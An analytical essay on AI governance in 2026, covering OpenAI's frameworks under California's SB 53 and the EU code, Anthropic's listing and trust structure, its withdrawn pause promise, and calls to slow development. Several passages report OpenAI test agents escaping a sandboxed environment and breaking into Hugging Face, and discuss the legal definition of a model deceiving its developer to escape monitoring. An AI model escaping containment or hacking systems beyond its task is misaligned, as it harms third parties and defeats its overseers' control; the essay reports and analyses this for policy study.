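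OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI (2026) said its existing Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes itself as meeting the baseline legal requirements in California and the EU, and the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that may go further.

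This division could weaken enforcement of SB 53. The law penalises large developers for failing to comply with their own "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the new document as its framework. If OpenAI broke a stricter promise that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had not broken the law. A court might disagree, because the new document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI approves releases. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them.

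OpenAI has an innocent explanation for keeping both documents. The Preparedness Framework changes with the company's research and defines some risks differently from the statutes, so merging the documents could make either harder to use. But penalties for breaking promises give a company a reason to promise less, whatever its original motive for writing a separate document.

The new framework is cautiously worded. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, possibly including independent evaluators. The EU code calls for more in most cases. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but it decides what is acceptable through its own "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

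### What the laws changed at OpenAI

OpenAI is the clearest case to examine because one document explains how it means to comply with both laws in force.

| Item | Before | After | What the laws did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Preparedness Framework | The same, plus the Frontier Governance Framework | Caused the second document and made it enforceable |
| Approval of releases | Leadership decides, and a board committee can halt a release | No known change | Described it |
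| Internal audit | Reviews at OpenAI's discretion | Legal and compliance reviews, and a yearly assessment of the framework | Caused the yearly schedule |
| Reporting channel for staff | Whistleblower hotline | SB 53 requires an anonymous channel and quarterly reports to directors | Fixed it in place and added to it |
| Outside evaluation | Agreements with outside evaluators | Outside evaluation remains optional under the framework | Described it |
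| Oversight in Europe | No separate body | The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk | Caused it |

OpenAI Ireland Limited supplies the company's models in the EU, and its board is formally a new overseer, with directors who "exercise systemic risk oversight" there. The framework does not explicitly let them stop a release, and a subsidiary's directors are in a weak position to resist the parent company. They could become more important if the Commission held the subsidiary responsible for a breach, because they would then have their own reasons to ask questions.

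OpenAI's legal department has a larger role than its Safety and Security Committee in keeping the framework up to date. The legal department decides which updates are needed. The committee receives material changes "for oversight", but the document does not require the committee to approve them.

The EU code also brought manipulation back into OpenAI's safety documents. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, and the new framework has a heading for it. OpenAI sets out three tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities, with examples, for hacking, weapons and loss of control. It has no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach there "exploratory" and prefers to monitor models after release. There is little sign yet that the code has changed what OpenAI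 does about manipulation before a launch.

OpenAI promises more in Europe than in California, as the economic view would predict, since the possible fines are much larger in Europe. For example, it promises to write a plan to fix the problem if it finds that it has not followed the EU code, and to update its report on a model if the grounds for considering the risks acceptable have seriously weakened. It makes no matching promise for California. However, the code calls for such updates and SB 53 does not, so OpenAI may just be following each text. The comparison could separate these explanations only if both laws contained the same duty.

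### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in violation of its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with frontier safety laws, including SB 53. Fortune (2026) described the dispute as a possible first test of the law.

The watchdog could not take the dispute to court itself, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Before 2026, a company that departed from its framework risked bad publicity, but now it can face a penalty. The accusation came from outside the government, as Americans for Responsible Innovation had expected.

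The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a gap in the law's reporting rules. A company must report a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines in four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or takes them, and this causes death or injury.
- The company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
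- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage to property.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the attack, or damage near that scale. OpenAI might have had to report it as deception, since the agents escaped their test environment and the test was meant to measure hacking. But OpenAI could argue that the agents exploited technical flaws without deceiving anyone, or that the attack did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. So the law may not have required OpenAI to report one of the most serious AI incidents of the year. Illinois has copied the same four definitions, so its shorter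 deadline would not change this.

In a list of security measures in its new framework, published six weeks before the attack, OpenAI wrote that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited access to outside networks. The agents' escape is a case of means–ends decoupling if OpenAI built the isolation it described and the agents defeated it, or of policy–practice decoupling if staff ran the tests without those protections. The California Attorney General alleges the latter, accusing OpenAI of putting safeguards on released models but deliberately leaving them out or removing them during experiments.

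Some of those experiments may have fallen outside the framework, which covers models that OpenAI has released but only "in some cases" models that it uses internally. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages the risks of internal use, but the company decides how much to include.

### California's choice of an older law

Bonta's November lawsuit asks for a penalty, per defendant and violation, equal to 1/400 of the maximum under SB 53. He may have preferred the older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance because they let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, while SB 53 provides only for fines when its safety rules are broken. Political scientists would call this conversion, because Bonta is using rules against dishonest traders and public hazards to supervise AI research. SB 53 allows the approach because its duties add to those in other laws.

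The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If that is true, OpenAI had the reporting channel that SB 53 requires but pressured employees not to use it, and the law failed where it might have had the most effect.

From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised report on what employees have told his office, and the state's Office of Emergency Services must do the same for the incidents that companies report. If staff at the largest companies reported almost nothing in a year like 2026, that would suggest they did not trust the protections or did not know about them.

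The European Commission has had even less time to act. By December 2026, it had held the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, and its competition cases against large technology companies have often taken years.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord, the companies' broadest common promise on governance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei signed it for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start".

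On paper, the accord calls for more structure than the state laws, since neither SB 53 nor SB 315 requires a company's board to oversee safety independently of its managers. But each signatory can decide what independence means, and the accord would become mandatory only if Congress turned its terms into law. The accord leaves that possibility open by mentioning possible future laws or regulations.

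OpenAI already met the accord's promise of board oversight. Its Safety and Security Committee had existed for two years, and the settlement with Bonta and Jennings protected it. Anthropic's trust could also elect directors before the accord. A new committee at Meta or xAI would be better evidence that the accord had changed something, if it could hold back a model and Zuckerberg or Musk could not simply replace its members.

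The accord's timing gives some support to the idea that a crisis creates an opening for reform. Basu describes it as Washington's answer to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. However, the American government responded to the 2026 incidents by obtaining a promise that companies would police themselves, whereas the British government responded to the Piper Alpha fire by giving a new regulator the power to keep a platform closed.

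### Additions without a veto

So far the pattern best fits the form of decoupling that Lauren Edelman found in employment law. AI companies wrote safety frameworks for their own purposes, and legislators then accepted them as the industry's best practice and made them the legal standard. The companies' lawyers now write the documents that define compliance. No judge has yet had to interpret an AI company's framework under SB 53, so the last step in Edelman's account, judicial deference, may not follow.

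Path dependence explains less here, because companies do not seem to have struggled to comply, and the laws required few changes that their contracts, schedules or habits would have obstructed. A law that required four months of testing before every release would better show whether inertia matters. The economic view fits better, since modest penalties have coincided with modest changes, but companies would also have changed little if the laws required little.

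The state laws have grown as theorists of layering would expect. New York's version shortened California's reporting deadline and tripled the penalty for repeat violations. Illinois kept both changes and added outside audits in July 2026, less than ten months after California acted. By comparison, Facebook's privacy orders took eleven years to progress from an assessor to a proposed veto over launches. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

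Supporters of SB 53 think collecting evidence is the right way to begin. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer (Ziosi et al., 2026), warns that governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and the state check their claims. The report concedes that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it hears about serious incidents.

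The authors know the subject well, but several are close to the organisations involved. One now works for the Californian agency that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the report has joined OpenAI. They use a form of path dependence to argue for getting the details right early. They expect the first decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports to shape California's approach for years.

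Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. A computing threshold that covers today's most dangerous models could miss equally dangerous ones once developers learn to train them with less computing power. The department does not have to review the penalty, which shrinks relative to the companies' size as they grow.

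Nothing the state laws have added yet gives a regulator the power to halt a release. Two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026 differ in their approach to this, according to National Law Review. The FRONTIER Act would create a uniform national standard with frameworks, audits and incident reports much like those in the state laws. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their models down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system could cause catastrophic harm.

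## Whether competition and investors undo safety governance at AI companies

No American regulator can yet halt the release of a dangerous AI model, so holding one back is mostly up to the company that built it. An economist would expect a company to drop its own safety rules once they cost too much. Anthropic is a good test of this because its founders designed its governance to withstand pressure from investors. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not.

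### What the trust controls after the listing

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 on terms that prevent ordinary investors from outvoting its founders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of share. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. The seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1%, although by Lichtenberg's figures they own only about a tenth of the company. Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that Anthropic created to protect its mission, holds the only Class T share, which has no expiry date and lets the trustees choose directors.

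Stokel-Walker counts four of Anthropic's seven directors as the trust's, which would be a majority. But the trustees do not fully control the fourth seat, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody |
| One | The trust | The board's nominating committee, for both appointment and removal |
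| Three | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | Nobody |

The founders will probably control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires this committee to be independent but makes an exception where one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic used the exception to give a committee seat to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The exception applies because the trust can elect a majority of the board, and it allows a founder to help decide who completes that majority.

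Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous. The trustees cannot forbid it, because the filing gives them no authority over daily management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* They could replace three directors with people who shared their view, but those three would still need a fourth vote, and the trustees could not appoint a fourth ally unless the nominating committee agreed.

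The question might never reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring such decisions to go to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

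Vacancies can also weaken the trust. In early October, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats was empty. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties.

One of the five trustee seats is also empty. The four trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke has experience supervising companies whose failures hurt the public, but none of the four is mainly known for work on AI safety, so they would probably have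 to rely on others to tell them how dangerous a model was.

### Who can overrule the trustees

In 2023 the lawyers who designed the trust wrote that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the charter in force before the listing. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's agreement. Any way around the trustees must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

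After reading the filing, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on certain matters through Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Outside investors who wanted to weaken the trust would presumably have to persuade the founders and employees first.

Insiders defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening to leave. If Anthropic's trustees blocked a popular launch, its employees could make the same threat. On thezvi's reading, employees and founders could also lawfully outvote the trustees. Employees who have pledged stock to charity may care more about the mission than most, but they may also believe that it requires Anthropic to stay ahead.

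The founders' hold ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company. Their Class F share then disappears, while the trust's share continues. The board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would stop public shareholders from replacing all the directors at once.

### What investors were told about profit and the mission

Anthropic warned investors that it could delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, even if this hurt the value of their shares in the near term, NDTV Profit reports. It also warned that its board may not settle conflicts in their favour, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* Anthropic states in its filing that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of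 voting rights*. Holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

These warnings help safety in one respect, because investors who bought shares after reading them would find it hard to argue in court that a delayed launch had betrayed them. However, the law leaves directors just as free to launch. Anthropic told investors that the law protects its directors if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider shareholders, the public benefit and the people the company affects. A board could weigh all three and still release a risky model. OpenAI's directors have less freedom, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware made them consider only the mission on safety issues. On this point, outside pressure on OpenAI produced a stricter duty than Anthropic's founders chose for themselves.

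Only shareholders can sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the public benefit, and according to CNA they must hold 2% of the stock or shares worth $2 million. At the offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, which a small fund or a group of individuals could afford. But courts have very few precedents to guide them, and no law requires an independent audit of whether the company serves its mission. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, is quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* as expecting the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

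### The promise to pause

One such test came before the listing. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. It argued mainly that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The careful developer, it said, would also lose its place at the frontier and much of its ability to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic would still publish its plans and risk reports, but it now treated the most expensive precautions as something for the whole industry to adopt together.

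Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing is difficult, and that Anthropic now gives that difficulty as its reason for dropping the promise. Anthropic also knew in 2023 that it had strong rivals. It could answer that it had hoped other companies and governments would follow its example, and that by 2026 they had not followed it far enough.

Anthropic's argument matches the release game, in which a company that delays alone earns less than one that joins the race. But the game justifies dropping only an unconditional promise to pause. A company can still promise to pause if its main rivals do, and it loses little if they refuse. For this to work, each company must be able to check what the others are doing.

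Anthropic has moved towards such a position. In June 2026 its research institute recommended that the world preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company filed confidentially for its listing the same week. The essay rejects the charge of hypocrisy, noting that one of Anthropic's safety positions had brought the company real and continuing harm that spring.

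The October filing shows how much a pause could cost. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic told investors that its plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, put Anthropic's cloud computing contracts at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which can't be cancelled. Spread evenly, that would be $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion a month, compared with average revenue of $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter.

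Anthropic could afford a short pause despite these contracts. It could keep selling its existing models and use the computers to run them. At the end of June it also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the contracts for at least two years. The greater danger is that customers would leave for a better model, and a long pause would make that more likely. The contracts still make growth harder to give up, much as Harrow's bonuses and rented computers supported its quarterly launches.

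The trust did not prevent the withdrawal. It can limit shareholders' power over the board, but the pressure that Anthropic described came from competitors, and Anthropic cannot slow OpenAI or Google by changing its own share structure. Investors influenced OpenAI more directly in 2024, when they made their money conditional on changes to its governance. Anthropic's investors have fewer formal powers, but they can sell their shares if growth disappoints, which would make it harder for the company to raise money and pay staff in stock.

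### An outside assessment and a public rebuke

In November 2026 the research group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It separately criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration.

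Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. This may well be true. A method that speeds up AI research would be dangerous if careless developers used it, but it would also be one of Anthropic's most valuable trade secrets. Anthropic therefore had both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy, and the redactions do not show which mattered more.

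The episode still compares well with the old pollution audits in Gujarat, where auditors rarely reported anything their clients would dislike. METR published an awkward finding two weeks before the largest stock market listing on record. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed, so METR's assessment may not have prompted the disclosure. METR had access to the evidence but no power to stop anything, and readers without that access had to take its central finding largely on trust.

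On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's withdrawn promise to pause. Over 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signatories want AI development to go faster and others want it to stop, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do.

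The listing went ahead, and the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price. Investors evidently did not expect the criticism to cost the company much. This is only weak evidence about commercial pressure, because many things affect a share price on the first day of trading. But a public reprimand seems unlikely to restrain a company unless customers, staff or regulators act on it.

### Companies that asked for stricter rules

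Commercial interests can also favour oversight. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security, and to protect their systems better throughout development. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls this a "surprising 180" and says OpenAI opposed the law in 2024. SB 53 did not exist until 2025, so the date better fits SB 1047, an earlier California bill that OpenAI opposed and the governor vetoed. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois law, which requires outside audits.

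The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was responding to a recent accident. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test the month before, and SB 53 does little to address accidents of that kind. The changes OpenAI requested target that gap quite precisely. By August, however, the company was already tightening its own monitoring, so a rule requiring everyone to do the same would have been easier for it to meet than for a rival that had not started.

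A preference for one national rule could explain the request equally well. According to Engadget, OpenAI hinted that, without a federal law, the states were laying the foundation for a national standard. A company that expects Congress to copy California's rules has good reason to help write them. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, OpenAI reportedly supports the FRONTIER Act, which would set such a standard.

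Aidan Gomez of Cohere suspects another kind of self-interest. He argues that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead, though he competes with them and so has an interest in this view too. The California law's revenue threshold weakens his argument as an explanation of OpenAI's request to the state, because it exempts the smallest newcomers from the law's heaviest duties. The argument would be stronger against federal rules that covered every developer.

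OpenAI's position on a second federal bill may be better evidence for choosing between these explanations. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been drafting a law that would let the commerce secretary subject new models to safety checks before release. Infocom lists it among measures OpenAI reportedly supports. Such checks could delay OpenAI's own launches, and a company that wanted only rules that cost little to follow, or a barrier against newcomers, would have little reason to accept them. But the bill was still unfinished, and supporting a general idea is easier than supporting a text with deadlines and penalties.

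### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly. He promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same terms as employees. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) records the responses. Altman agreed and made the same promise about evaluators, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work.

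Some of the pressure came from staff. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". One resignation carries far less weight than the mass threat to resign that brought Altman back in 2023, but it shows that employees do not always push for faster growth.

A joint slowdown could break competition law. If the largest companies in an industry agree to release products later, they are restricting output, as cartels do. Customers would get new models later whether the motive was safety or profit, and a court could not easily tell the two motives apart. Infocom reports that lawyers had warned of this legal risk, and that Amodei asked the government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought no exemption was necessary.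 He said OpenAI had been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework, but gave no details.

A law that delayed every release would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with one another. It would also bind companies that would otherwise break their word. But President Trump rejected the calls to slow down, arguing that China would get ahead. Later that month the companies signed the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. According to thezvi, Anthropic's October filing kept the promise about evaluators, which the company could carry out alone, but made slowing down depend on the rest of the industry.

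### Who outside a company can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give away control of AI through one delegation after another, until nobody can refuse. They define control as identifiable people being able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action in time, and being held accountable if they fail. They want every AI company to state who inside it can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can examine it. A proper answer would name a person, a date and a number that others can measure. It would also describe a method of stopping the system that someone has used or tested, or admit that nobody has done so.

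Amodei compared his plan for evaluators to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the plan but think it lacks three things that make bank supervision work: a bank cannot stop its supervisor's pay, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and its strongest powers include freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Even these powers fail if the supervisor does not use them. The Swiss regulator had been worried about Credit Suisse for years but had not taken its strongest measure when the bank collapsed in 2023.

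The paper found no laboratory that had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a partial exception. It can halt a release and belongs to the nonprofit foundation, but most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of management than OpenAI's foundation but have less power over a release.

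The paper asks companies to begin by publishing who holds each power, which one company could do without waiting for the rest. Contracts could then give an outsider the power to stop a release, and laws could make the arrangement permanent. The paper supports this order with a survey of fifty older safeguards, such as referees and second signatures, almost all of which began as a single rule that one party adopted on its own. However, the survey covers only safeguards that lasted long enough to be remembered, and leaves out voluntary rules that lapsed. Anthropic's promise to pause also began as a rule that one company adopted on its own.

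### Whether mandates held where promises gave way

Companies have so far abandoned voluntary commitments more readily than legal ones.

| Commitment | Source | Start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Voluntary | September 2023 | Withdrawn after 29 months |
| OpenAI's tracking of persuasion as a risk | Voluntary | December 2023 | Dropped after 16 months |
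| EU duties for general-purpose models | Law | August 2025 | In force for 16 months, with fines possible for four |
| OpenAI committee's power to halt releases | Settlement | October 2025 | In force for 13 months |
| SB 53's duty to follow a published framework | Law | January 2026 | In force for 11 months, with one alleged breach and no ruling |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks covered by its voluntary framework, then had to address it again to follow the EU's code of practice, though only in general terms. This case comes closest to a direct comparison, because the same company faced the same risk with and without outside pressure.

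In most of the other cases, the mandates survived partly because they required less. No law required a company to stop training a model, which was the most expensive of Anthropic's promises. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic withdrew that promise, but the law did not prevent this because the promise was in a voluntary policy. Even if the promise had been in the framework Anthropic wrote for the law, the company could have removed it by publishing the change and its reasons. The power of OpenAI's committee is a better example of a mandate that protects a costly safeguard, since each month of delay can cost the company far more than a fine. But nobody outside the company knows whether the committee has used that power since the settlement.

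The mandates are also very new. The oldest has been in force for 16 months. Anthropic's promise to pause was still in place after 16 months too, in January 2025.
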